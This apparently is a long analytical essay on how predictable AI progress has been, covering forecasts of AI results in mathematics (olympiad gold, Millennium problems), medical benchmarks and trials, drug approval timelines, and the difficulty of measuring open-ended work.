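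The late dates have a similar problem. Every advance in the collection had happened by March 2026, so the models' predictions could be late by any amount but early by only a little. A fair test would include advances that people expected by then but never came. Llama 3.3, the weakest model at choosing methods, had the best score for dates, apparently because it tended to name dates in the near future.

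People did better than one of the models, GPT-4o, on yes-or-no questions about 100 AI-related advances. With the same background material, they answered 73% correctly and GPT-4o answered 52.5%. On methods, the figures were 67% and 40%. But GPT-4o was already two years old, and the participants answered after many of the events had happened. They were told to skip any event they recognised, though some hindsight may have remained.

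The models were better at predicting the dates of advances in AI than of those in biology, chemistry, physics or medicine. They were worse at picking the method behind an advance in AI (53% average accuracy) than in biology (64%). The history of reasoning models fits this pattern only loosely, because their general approach was easier to predict than their date.

Wu and colleagues also asked the models some questions before anyone knew the answers, which avoids hindsight. In April 2026 the best score on the computer-use benchmark OSWorld-Verified was 79.6%, and they asked when it would reach 83%. Every model gave a date later than May 2026, when Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.4%.

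## Is progress in mathematics easier to predict?

Those poor results cover science as a whole. Progress in mathematics should be easier to forecast, because a program can compare an answer with the correct one or check a formal proof step by step. Developers can use these quick checks to train models, and testers can use them to measure progress easily. Forecasts should also be easy to grade, since a proof either exists by the stated date or doesn't. Стандарт's *AI реши задача на хилядолетието с награда за 1 милион долара* quotes Andrew Granville, a number theorist in Montreal, who explains AI's speed in mathematics similarly, saying that people can tell a computer exactly what the goal is, which they can't do when they ask for a beautiful poem.

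### How a checkable answer trains a model

To train a model on checkable answers, a developer needs a set of problems and a program that can mark the model's attempts. Suppose the model writes eight solutions to one problem. Two end with the right answer and get a reward of 1, and the other six get 0, so the average is 0.25. A method such as GRPO then adjusts the model to make the steps in the two solutions with the right answer more likely, because they scored 0.75 above average. It makes the steps in the other six slightly less likely, because they scored 0.25 below average. The developer repeats this over many thousands of problems.

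The model learns nothing from a problem if all eight attempts earn the same reward. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that a group of eight contains both a success and a failure is:

1 − p^8 − (1 − p)^8

| Success rate per attempt | 0.01% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the group teaches something | 0.08% | 7.7% | 57% | 99% | 7.7% |

A developer therefore can't train a model directly on a famous conjecture, because almost every attempt would fail. The model has to learn on problems it sometimes solves and carry the skill over to harder ones. The pattern in the table may also explain why mathematics scores tend to stay low and then climb fast. Once a model solves even a tenth of one kind of problem, most groups of attempts produce a useful training signal.

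A program that checks only final answers can reward a solution that reached the right number by bad reasoning. A proof checker such as Lean avoids this, but a person still has to read the statement being proved. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains that Lean confirms that a proof establishes the claim at the top of the file, but not that this claim correctly states the famous problem.

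### Verifier's law

Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law*, extends the idea beyond mathematics. Some tasks, such as a sudoku, take far longer to solve than to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do. Other tasks take much longer to check than to do. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but it would take years to find out whether it is good for people. Wei calls these differences the asymmetry of verification.

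His "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every solvable task that is easy to verify. He breaks verifiability into five properties, which apply to three kinds of task roughly as follows.

| Property | Competition problem with an answer key | Formal proof of an open conjecture | Benefits of a new diet |
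|---|---|---|---|
| People agree on what a good solution is | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| A check takes seconds | Yes | Sometimes hours | No, years |
| Testers can check many solutions at once | Yes | Yes | With difficulty |
| The check closely tracks quality | Mostly | Yes | Poorly |
| Testers can rank solutions, not just pass or fail them | No | No | Yes |

Wei responds to the two "no" entries for mathematics by pointing out that averaging pass-or-fail results over many problems gives a smooth measure of a model's performance. That works for competition problems, but a single open problem such as the Riemann hypothesis gives nothing to average over, and an attempt that nearly proves it may score zero, just as a nonsensical one would. Wei's example of a problem with all five properties is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of a fixed size, where every arrangement has a measurable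 result. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that repeatedly proposes and tests solutions, improved the answer.

People can also make a task easier to verify by preparing checks in advance, such as an answer key or a good set of software tests. A forecaster can look for fields where people are doing this.

The law is much better at predicting the order in which AI will solve problems than at predicting when. It uses the word "proportional" without giving units, and the word "solvable" makes it impossible to refute, because a defender can always say that an unsolved problem was not solvable yet. Wei does offer a loose date, expecting AI to solve every solvable problem with all five properties within a few years. The law would have done badly on the milestones that AI researchers forecast in 2016, because AI was slower to reach the one for Angry Birds than the one for essays. But Wei links the law's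 importance to reinforcement learning that works across many kinds of task, which developers did not have then.

### Erdil's case for starting from data and rewards

In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Ege Erdil (2025) thinks that if AI can already do a task to some degree, extending the trend is usually the more reliable way to predict how fast it will improve. If AI can't do the task at all, there is no trend to extend, so he recommends reasoning from how much training data exists, how much a reward signal costs, and how efficiently the human brain does the task.

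Erdil's evidence is a series of failed extrapolations. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could do at the time, which included neither programming nor mathematics. In 2013 the economists Carl Frey and Michael Osborne expected computers to do well on tasks with measurable criteria for success, because programmers could write rules for them. Language models later learned many tasks for which nobody had written rules. Erdil accepts that clear criteria still matter, but because they make reinforcement learning easier.

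People have highly efficient built-in methods for seeing and moving, but not for scientific reasoning. Based on this comparison with the brain, Erdil expects AI to match people first where it has more data and where the human method is less efficient. Mathematics fits that description well, and rewards for training AI on it are easy to produce.

Erdil also gives a rough probability of human-level AI by 2030. He supposes that finding a learning algorithm as good as the brain's will take a total amount of computing between what people have used so far, at most about 10^30 operations, and 10^45, a physical limit on what evolution could have used, with each power of ten equally likely. If the total grows a thousandfold by 2030, it covers 3 of the 15 powers, which gives a 20% chance. He halves this to allow for errors in the model, then argues that the true figure should be well above 10% because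 developers have shortcuts that evolution lacked. Starting from 10^26, the low end of his estimate for computing so far, gives 16% before halving. The estimate depends mainly on the assumption that every power of ten is equally likely, but his argument about the order doesn't depend on it.

Erdil's argument is a good explanation of the jump that reasoning models made in mathematics, but it is not a prediction, because he wrote it in March 2025, when he already had charts showing the jump.

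### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

Forecasts made before reasoning models existed are a harder test of predictability. In February 2022, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky were arguing about whether AI would improve gradually or abruptly. They looked for an event they disagreed on and chose an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* quotes Christiano's final estimate of 8%. Yudkowsky's was above 16%. Participants in the 2022 persuasion tournament forecast the same milestone, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives their figures.

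| Forecaster, 2022 | Chance of gold by 2025 | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | 0.95 |
| Christiano | 8% | 0.85 |
| Specialists in the tournament | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| Yudkowsky | Above 16% | Below 0.71 |

In July 2025 experimental language models from OpenAI and Google each achieved a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Yudkowsky had the better forecast, but the minimum probability he had stated was also below 50%. An observer who had found the two men equally credible should have moved to odds of at least 2 to 1 in Yudkowsky's favour, which is a modest change.

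Forecasts improved as the date approached. In early July 2025, a question listed beside Metaculus' *In what year will the XTX AI International Math Olympiad main prize* (2023) forecast that a publicly available model would win gold in January 2026. The models that won gold later that month were not public, so the forecast was not strictly wrong, and its timing was about right. Some people had also bet money on the outcome, as in *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*.

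The medal was a noisier measure than it seemed. Both models solved the same five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) finds that those five were no harder than problems AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than any it had solved. If one of those five had been much harder, the same models could have missed gold, and the forecasts in the table would have looked sensible. Christiano had separately put the chance of an AI solving the hardest problem at 4%, and neither model solved it in 2025. The 2026 results leave less room for luck. Several AI systems got full marks, which only seven of the 666 human contestants did, according to NDTV.

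The models that won gold at the IMO in 2025 wrote their proofs in ordinary prose, which was also a surprise for anyone who reasoned from checkability alone. That reasoning favours formal systems such as Google's AlphaProof, which writes proofs that a program can verify. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* had given AlphaProof a 70% chance of gold that year. *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* quotes the company as saying that prose proofs run to several pages and are hard to verify, so it had to go beyond clear-cut, checkable rewards.

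### FrontierMath Tier 4

Scores rose even faster on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath. The best score was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025. The Chinese technology site QbitAI reported that by September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and that Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated.

A trend in general capability would not have been enough to predict this. Under Ho and colleagues' formula, with an invented steepness (α) of 2 and the growth they measured after April 2024, a score of 5% would have reached about 21% in those 14 months. Reaching 97.6% would have required an α of about 8. This comparison is rough because the test was revised. But on any test, a forecaster has hardly any data for estimating α while nearly every score is close to zero.

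### Forecasts for the Millennium problems

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. The equations can break down when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. ERR's *Matemaatika kuulsaimaid miljonipreemiaid ei taha mitte keegi* reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked on the proof for 88 hours, at an estimated cost of at least $10 million. A few mathematicians coordinated the run but did not contribute as experts. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed ten weeks later.

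Almost no published forecast had put such results in 2026. In mid-2025, the prediction market *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* stood at 31%. On the looser question of whether AI would solve or substantially help to solve one of the problems, the experts and superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel both put the chance at about 20% by 2030. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* gives the experts' median forecast for 2040 as 60%.

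Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) sets a stricter test, since the AI must work independently and a journal must publish the proof. Between January 2025 and June 2026, the median forecast moved from December 2033 to December 2035, and the probability of a date before 2030 fell from 39% to 26.5%. The forecasts moved later even though, in that period, AI had won Olympiad gold and OpenAI had announced that a language model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. Only 17 people had forecast by June 2026, and some probably hadn't updated their answers for months.

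*Assessing the Moonshots 2026 Predictions* (Frey, 2025) reviews the forecasts that the hosts of a technology podcast made for 2026. One host, Alex Wissner-Gross, predicted that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year, probably Navier–Stokes. Frey gave this a 15% chance, which scores 0.72. The prediction deserves credit for naming both the year and the problem. However, the same podcast also predicted a hundredfold increase in the size of the largest models, and people who make many bold predictions will get some right.

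Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said in early 2025 that his company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium problem. The timing was nearly right, but a rival solved one instead. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster on the panel, called that remark the biggest influence on his own forecast of a 40% chance by 2030, twice the panel's median. He also thought the FrontierMath benchmark's Tier 4 was a little closer to a Millennium problem than the Olympiad was, but he did not know how much weight to give it. Tier 4 was saturated in the same month as the Navier–Stokes result, so it would have given him little advance notice.

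Mayland gave only a 2% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2027, because the panel follows the Clay Mathematics Institute's rules, including the two-year wait. AI then produced two solutions in 2026, but his forecast will probably still get an almost perfect score. The Riemann proof effectively settled the panel's question about 2040, but even that question will stay formally open until the institute decides.

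### What specialists could see coming

For Navier–Stokes, specialists had some warning. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had used AI to show that two related sets of equations break down, building on earlier work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. RMF24's *AI pomogła zbliżyć się do rozwiązania słynnego problemu matematycznego* reports that, shortly before OpenAI's announcement, Terence Tao wrote that he saw no fundamental obstacle to extending the methods to Navier–Stokes and would not be surprised if AI with enough computing power managed it. Camilla Nobili of the University of Surrey was more doubtful. She thought repeating the same techniques would not be enough, because friction smooths out the flow in Navier–Stokes.

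Tao was much less accurate about the Riemann hypothesis. According to Mowshowitz, he said in October 2026 that a proof needed something beyond current AI and might come in 2050. Alpöge announced his proof 35 days later, 24 years before Tao's date. An important ingredient had already been public for about ten days when Tao gave his estimate. Alpöge dates the work that led to his proof from an OpenAI result announced on 6 October.

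An earlier sign came from work on the Riemann hypothesis, which says that the nontrivial zeros of a certain function, an infinite set of numbers, all lie on one line. Over more than 50 years, mathematicians had proved this for at least 41.6% of the zeros. ČT24's *AI zkusila vyřešit Riemannovu hypotézu. Výsledek naznačuje, jak může brzy vypadat věda* reports that in August an Anthropic model raised the figure to 67.2% within weeks. The model's first 650 ideas failed. On a second try, about 60 agents worked for a day and a half, and only two of them produced the main ideas.

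That was good evidence that AI could do new work on the problem, but the 67.2% figure didn't mean that a proof was two-thirds complete, because a method that handles most of the zeros may be unable to handle the rest. Alpöge's proof instead adapted a 1969 argument about a simpler version of the problem.

Forecasters reacted to the autumn's results, but too little. On Metaculus, the projected date for a proof moved from the 2040s in July to 2035 just before the announcement. The AI model Claude did no better. When asked about a 40-day window, it gave a 0.05% chance and called any estimate above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. Its estimate is close to the 0.07% given by Laplace's rule for 40 days, counting from 1859.

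Two people can claim to have predicted the date correctly. In December 2024, Matt Schwartz made an even-odds bet with the mathematician Daniel Litt that someone would prove the hypothesis by the end of 2026, and he won $200. In July 2026, a user called Myk posted a story online in which the hypothesis is settled on 21 November, the day independent checkers confirmed the actual proof. In the same story, Gödel's theorem is overturned in February 2027, so the match looks like luck.

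By 2025 forecasters had good reasons to expect AI to improve at mathematics earlier than at most other work. The training method was public, scores were rising, and Wei and Erdil had each explained why checkable or data-rich tasks should come first. Tao predicted, in Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems*, that within a few years AI would work through thousands of conjectures and solve a few high-profile ones. In October 2026 OpenAI released 706 significant results at once, according to Understanding AI. Forecasters who correctly expected progress often misjudged its speed, as Ajeya Cotra did in her forecast for mathematics in 2026.

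### Why nobody knows how hard an open problem is

A forecaster can estimate the difficulty of a benchmark problem by timing people on it or seeing which models solve it. For an open problem, the forecaster has only a record of failed attempts. These can show that certain approaches don't work, or that people lacked the patience to finish them, but they are weak evidence about approaches nobody has tried. The Jacobian conjecture, a statement about systems of polynomial equations, had been open for 87 years when Alpöge announced in July 2026 that an Anthropic model had found a counterexample that day, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*.

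Mathematicians may not know whether to try to prove a statement or disprove it. David Silvester of the University of Manchester told New Scientist that Navier–Stokes was so hard partly because nobody knew whether to prove that smooth solutions always exist or to find a case where they break down. When someone spends a career trying to prove the wrong answer, the problem looks harder than it is.

Opinions about what a proof will require can change quickly as well. A writer for Scientific American regularly asks mathematicians which Millennium problem will be solved next. They began to name one that experts had earlier said was centuries out of reach. In March 2026 Tao said mathematicians were fairly sure that the Riemann hypothesis needed either a new type of mathematics or a new link between distant areas. That may well be true of the proof they now have, but nobody could have predicted from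 it how long an AI would take to find that proof.

Even a perfect forecast of AI's progress would leave the date of a solution very uncertain if the problem's difficulty is poorly known. Suppose a forecaster knows that the effort AI can put into a problem will grow exactly tenfold a year, and believes that a solution needs between one and a million times today's effort, with each tenfold range equally likely. The solution could then come at any time in the next six years, with a median of three. If effort grows tenfold every two years instead, the range is twelve years and the median six.

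Even a finished proof gives only a rough idea of how hard the problem was. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in his weekly newsletter that within days of Alpöge's announcement, Anthropic had used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The first version was therefore more than 200 times longer than necessary.

### The problems that are still open

According to Yam News, the Millennium problems still unsolved in late November 2026 were P versus NP, the Hodge conjecture, the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture and half of the Yang–Mills problem. OpenAI had published partial results on Hodge and on Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer. All four have goals as clear as those of the solved problems, and the same proof checkers are available for them, so checkability can't explain why they have stayed unsolved longer.

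P versus NP asks, roughly, whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. In the week of the Riemann proof, a prediction market's odds of an answer before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50%. Mowshowitz calls this an overreaction, though he thinks 5% was too low. Anthropic has since proved a related statement, VP ≠ VNP, but that doesn't settle P versus NP. Andrei Sobolevsky, a mathematician in Moscow, made a more cautious forecast in September in RTVI's *Осталось пять «задач тысячелетия»*. He expected most of the remaining millennium problems to be solved within five to ten years, but admitted that he was largely guessing.

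Progress has been slower in the search for elliptic curves of high rank, even though the task suits AI unusually well. An elliptic curve is a kind of cubic equation, and its rank measures how rich its solutions in fractions are. A computer can quickly check a claimed lower bound on the rank, and a higher bound is clearly better, so the search has all five of Wei's properties. Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the record from at least 29 to at least 32, as Quanta Magazine reported in *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits*. The searches used a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. Mathematicians still don't know whether ranks have an upper limit, and finding more record curves could not prove that they do.

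## Is progress in medicine easier to predict?

Medicine shares some of the features that make AI progress in mathematics predictable. Its licensing exams have answer keys, and most illnesses eventually get a diagnosis that researchers can compare with an AI's answer. But people who forecast "AI in medicine" may mean when a model passes written tests, when it matches clinicians on realistic cases, or when regulators approve it and people use it. These dates can be years apart, and forecasting each one takes different evidence.

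### Written tests

*Can large language models reason about medical questions?* (Liévin, Hother and colleagues, 2022) found that InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, could often recall expert knowledge and reason with it on exam questions. On MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US licensing exam, Google's Med-PaLM scored 67.2% in December 2022, when the pass mark was about 60%. Its successor scored 86.5% five months later, and OpenAI's o1-preview reached 96% in late 2024. MedQA went from a bare pass to saturation in about two years, as many other benchmarks have, so a forecaster with no medical knowledge could have predicted this from how long benchmarks usually take to saturate.

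Specialists' forecasts were much less accurate for a harder test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters about when AI would match a top team of virologists on a test about troubleshooting experiments. Most expected this to happen after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 did it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

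HealthBench, which is closer to everyday use, contains 5,000 health conversations, and 262 physicians wrote the criteria for scoring a model's replies. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) gives early scores of 32% for GPT-4o and 60% for o3, which came out less than a year later. OpenAI's newest model scored 56.9% in September 2026, according to the company's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), whereas another year of gains at the earlier pace would have brought the score to 88%.

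This doesn't mean that AI stopped getting better at medicine. OpenAI believes HealthBench is approaching a noise ceiling, above which differences in score mostly reflect inconsistent grading. Answer length also matters, because a longer answer has more chances to satisfy the criteria. OpenAI now corrects for this. On HealthBench Professional, a newer test based on clinicians' uses of AI, the correction is:

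adjusted score = raw score − 1.47 × (length − 2,000) / 500

Length is the average number of characters in an answer.

| Model | Raw score | Average length | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57.2 | 3,818 | 51.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.1 | 3,228 | 60.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 68.2 | 3,185 | 64.7 |

Astra leads GPT-5.5 by 11 points before the correction and 13 after it, so most of the gain comes from better content. On the original HealthBench, Astra's adjusted lead is less than 2 points, so measured progress between the two models depends heavily on the test. OpenAI trusts the newer test more because gains on it better predict gains on other health tests. But the newer test has little history to extrapolate from, and OpenAI revised Astra's health scores 19 days after release because it had misconfigured the evaluation.

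Tests with free-form answers are hard to grade. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) draws on 9,217 scores from 160 clinicians in seven studies. Leading AI models often disagreed with the physicians, and with each other, when they graded the same answers. A smaller model, fine-tuned on a few examples of physicians' grading, scored answers about as consistently as physicians did. Developers could use a cheap grader like this to check more kinds of medical work and to train models. But it learns to reproduce physicians' judgment, so it may not recognise an answer that is better than the physicians' own.

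### Realistic cases

*Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) compared OpenAI's o1 models with physicians in six experiments. One used the records of 79 randomly selected emergency patients in Boston. At three points in each patient's care, o1 and two experienced physicians listed the likely diagnoses. Two other physicians graded the lists without knowing who had written them. The table shows how often a list included the right diagnosis or a very close one.

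| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 65.8% | 54.4% | 48.1% |
| First examination by a doctor | 69.6% | 60.8% | 50.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 79.7% | 75.9% | 68.4% |

o1 was ahead of the better physician by nine patients on arrival and by three at admission. *Science* published the study in April 2026, with 76 cases and similar results, according to the medical reference service epocrates. By then o1 was almost 17 months old and OpenAI had replaced it several times. A forecaster who waits for journals to report that AI has matched physicians will date the event more than a year late.

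The other experiments show that a new model can improve unevenly within one field. On six diagnostic cases, the median score rose from 92% with GPT-4 to 97% with o1-preview. On five cases about what to do next for a patient, it rose from 42% to 86%. Physicians using ordinary references had scored 74% on the diagnostic cases and 34% on the others. The samples are tiny, but diagnosis scores alone, already near the maximum with GPT-4, would not have predicted the jump in managing patients. o1-preview did about as well as GPT-4 at estimating the probability of a disease.

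The emergency experiment also tested only part of a doctor's work. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey pointed out that the AI was giving second opinions on diagnosis, not making decisions in real time. In KIOS's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors* (2026), Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, doubted that the AI would have done as well with the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital.

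Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, which works through a case step by step, was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases, according to Revell's *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (2026). International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) reports that it also chose tests with lower estimated costs in a controlled simulation. In the same month, Xi's *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs* (2026) described a study of 200 cases in which the tests and referrals that language models recommended cost 3.2 times as much as the physicians' choices. The difference may be because Microsoft designed its system to take the cost of tests into account. A forecast of whether AI will raise or lower medical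 costs therefore has to specify the system.

Studies with real patients are rarer. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 patients at a Boston clinic chatted with Google's AMIE up to five days before an appointment. A physician watched every chat and never had to stop one. Eight weeks after the appointment, the researchers looked up each patient's final diagnosis. AMIE had listed it in 90% of cases and had included it among its first three suggestions in 75%. Evaluators who didn't know whether the AI or a clinician had written each plan rated the diagnoses about equally good, but judged the clinicians' treatment plans more practical and more cost-effective.

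AMIE beat primary care doctors on 30 of 32 measures in earlier simulated interviews. Its advantage was much less clear in the clinic, although the version tested there used a newer model. The comparison is imperfect because the clinicians could examine their patients and read AMIE's chat beforehand. The clinic study excluded emergencies, pregnant patients and mental health complaints, so the result may not hold for harder cases.

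### From good answers to better health

A model's good answers help patients only if somebody acts on them. On the six diagnostic cases in the o1 study, GPT-4 alone scored 92%, but physicians who could consult it scored only 76%, compared with 74% for physicians without it.

Ordinary users gained even less in a study that Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford released in 2025. They gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical situations and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. Language models working alone named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same models did so in less than 35%, no better than a control group who could use any sources they liked. The models' test scores would have been almost no help in predicting this result.

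*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest evidence on patients' health, from a randomised trial at 16 clinics in Kenya. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients. The 103 clinical officers (practitioners with a three-year diploma) worked either with or without an AI that checked their notes and raised alerts. The AI cost about four cents per patient.

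Officers with the AI wrote better notes and more often recorded an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of their patients, compared with 2.0% of patients whose officers didn't have the AI. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, with a 95% interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but a modest one is possible.

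One reason may be that officers often didn't follow the advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the most serious alerts and rated 92% of the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. The officers followed it fully in only 20% of cases and not at all in 23%. To forecast the effect on patients, someone in 2025 would have needed to estimate how often officers would follow the advice as well as the model's ability.

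### Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. According to The New Republic, he said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, but added that it might take ten. The economist Gans, who was in the audience, distinguishes Hinton's prediction about AI from his advice about training.

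The five-year version of the prediction failed. A 2021 *BMJ* review covered 36 AI systems for breast screening, and 34 of them were less accurate than a single radiologist. The ten-year version is harder to grade, because Hinton didn't say which images he meant or how to measure "better". In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, screening with AI support found 29% more cancers than standard reading by two radiologists and cut the reading workload by 44%. This is strong evidence that AI helps with one kind of scan, but radiologists were still involved. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, points out in Smithsonian Magazine's *How AI will reshape radiology* that even a system that is more reliable on average will make some mistakes that people would not.

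As a forecast about jobs, the prediction got the direction wrong. The number of active radiologists in the US grew by about 10% in ten years, according to *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, and there were 7,469 vacancies in May 2026. At the Mayo Clinic, the number rose by 55%, to 400, according to *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* (Radiology Business). Hinton said in 2025 that he had been speaking only about image analysis.

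Demand explains part of the growth. Radiologists' caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, partly because AI tools had made scans cheaper and faster. One company's software saves radiologists nearly an hour per shift. If a shift lasts eight hours, they can read at most about 14% more scans in that time, which is less than the growth in caseloads. Radiologists also advise other doctors and monitor patients, and some carry out procedures.

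Payment rules are another obstacle to replacing radiologists. Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public health insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. A forecaster who considered the rules on signing and payment in 2016 would have expected radiologists to keep their jobs well after AI could read many scans. Advice about training needed a forecast of jobs, because a radiology residency takes five or six years. Someone who followed the advice in 2016 and chose another specialty would have missed the job openings created by the present shortage of radiologists.

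### Approval dates

A new drug normally passes through three phases of trials before a regulator reviews it. Each stage has a typical length and success rate, so a forecaster can estimate an approval date without knowing how fast AI is improving.

One example is rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that Insilico Medicine found with AI. In September 2026, the company announced in *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* that Phase 3, usually the last and largest stage of testing, had begun. The lead investigator expects approval in three to four years if things go well, or between late 2029 and late 2030.

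The biotechnology industry group BIO has published success rates for drugs in development from 2011 to 2020. About 58% of drugs in Phase 3 went on to apply for US approval, and regulators approved about 91% of those applications:

0.58 × 0.91 ≈ 0.53

A drug entering Phase 3 therefore had slightly better than even odds of approval. Phase 3 took 3.3 years on average and the regulator's review another 1.3. Adding 4.6 years to September 2026 gives spring 2031, somewhat later than the investigator's range.

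Average success rates across all drugs may overstate rentosertib's chances. Three other drugs for the same disease failed in Phase 3 between 2021 and 2023, though another, nerandomilast, succeeded and won US approval in 2025. Rentosertib's encouraging earlier results came from only 71 patients over 12 weeks. A forecaster might reasonably put its chance of success somewhat below 50%.

Progress in AI hardly affects this forecast. Better models may bring later drugs into trials sooner, but testing a year of treatment still takes at least a year. The stages also make it easy to predict that some things won't happen by a given date. At the start of 2026, Phase 3 had yet to begin, so approval by the end of 2027 was already clearly very unlikely.

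### Utah's prescribing pilot

Rules for AI systems that treat patients can set a timetable too. In October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, choosing from a short list of topical treatments. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, from Becker's Hospital Review, describes how oversight loosens in stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions after they are issued until the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

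The dates of these changes depend on how quickly patients sign up. With 10 new patients a week, the second stage would begin after 10 weeks and the third after 50. With 50 a week, the third would begin after 10 weeks. An estimate of demand for acne treatment is therefore more useful for predicting these dates than a benchmark score, unless a safety problem interrupts the pilot.

The decision to allow the pilot was much harder to foresee. Utah had already let another company's AI renew nearly 200 common medications, which suggested the state might go further. But there is no trend line for when a state will create a new route to approval. Once the rules exist, the remaining steps are fairly predictable.

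### How long it takes to check

Medicine contains checkable tasks and open-ended ones, and the time and number of patients needed to judge a result help to tell them apart.

| What the AI helps to produce | How people check it | What the check takes |
|---|---|---|
| An exam answer | Answer key | Seconds |
| A diagnosis | The patient's later records | Eight weeks in the AMIE study |
| Better treatment decisions | Patients' health | 14 days and 9,691 patients in Kenya, with an unclear result |
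| A new drug | Trials and a regulator's review | About 4.6 years from the start of Phase 3 |

Exam questions are the part of medicine most like mathematics. Diagnosis can come close, because researchers can turn a slow check into a fast one by using old cases whose final diagnosis they already know. They can collect thousands of these cases and test a new model on them in a day. We should expect scores on these tests to keep rising quickly until grading errors hide further gains, though the virology forecasts show that even specialists can misjudge the date by years.

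Old records are much less useful for judging an AI's treatment advice. They show what happened after the doctor's choice, but not what would have happened if the patient had followed the AI's advice. Finding that out usually takes a new trial, which may have to be very large. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting a modest change in rare events such as deaths and hospital stays would have taken more than 100,000 patients. Treatment advice therefore has more in common with open-ended work, as do conversations in which patients must decide what to do.

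Approval, payment and employment follow institutional schedules. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that radiology employment will grow by 5% from 2024 to 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations, according to CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study*. A change in the rules on who may sign a radiology report could make that projection wrong even if AI's ability to read scans stayed the same.

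## Is progress on open-ended work predictable?

Treatment advice can eventually be partly checked against the patient's health, though this is slow. Much professional work can't be checked against an outcome in this way. A manager may never learn whether a different strategy would have done better, and two competent editors can disagree about whether a report is finished. Planning, research and management consist largely of such work, so most forecasts of general reasoning depend on how AI progresses at it.

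### Why a trend is hard to draw

A trend line requires many measurements made in the same way over several years. For checkable tasks, a program can make them with almost no human effort. Open-ended work has no answer key, so someone has to read and judge it, and the time this takes limits how small a change a tester can detect. Suppose experts would approve 40% of an old model's reports and 50% of a new model's. A tester would need about 385 reports from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. At an hour per report, one comparison would take 770 hours of expert time.

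Suitable experts are also getting harder to find. In ChinaTalk's *AI Evals for the Situation Room, Explained*, Florian Brand, a research engineer at Prime Intellect, says evaluation builders first hired undergraduates to write questions, then doctoral students, then leading specialists. Even the specialists are sometimes slightly wrong, and models have begun to catch their mistakes. When a model disagrees with the experts, a tester therefore can't be sure which is wrong.

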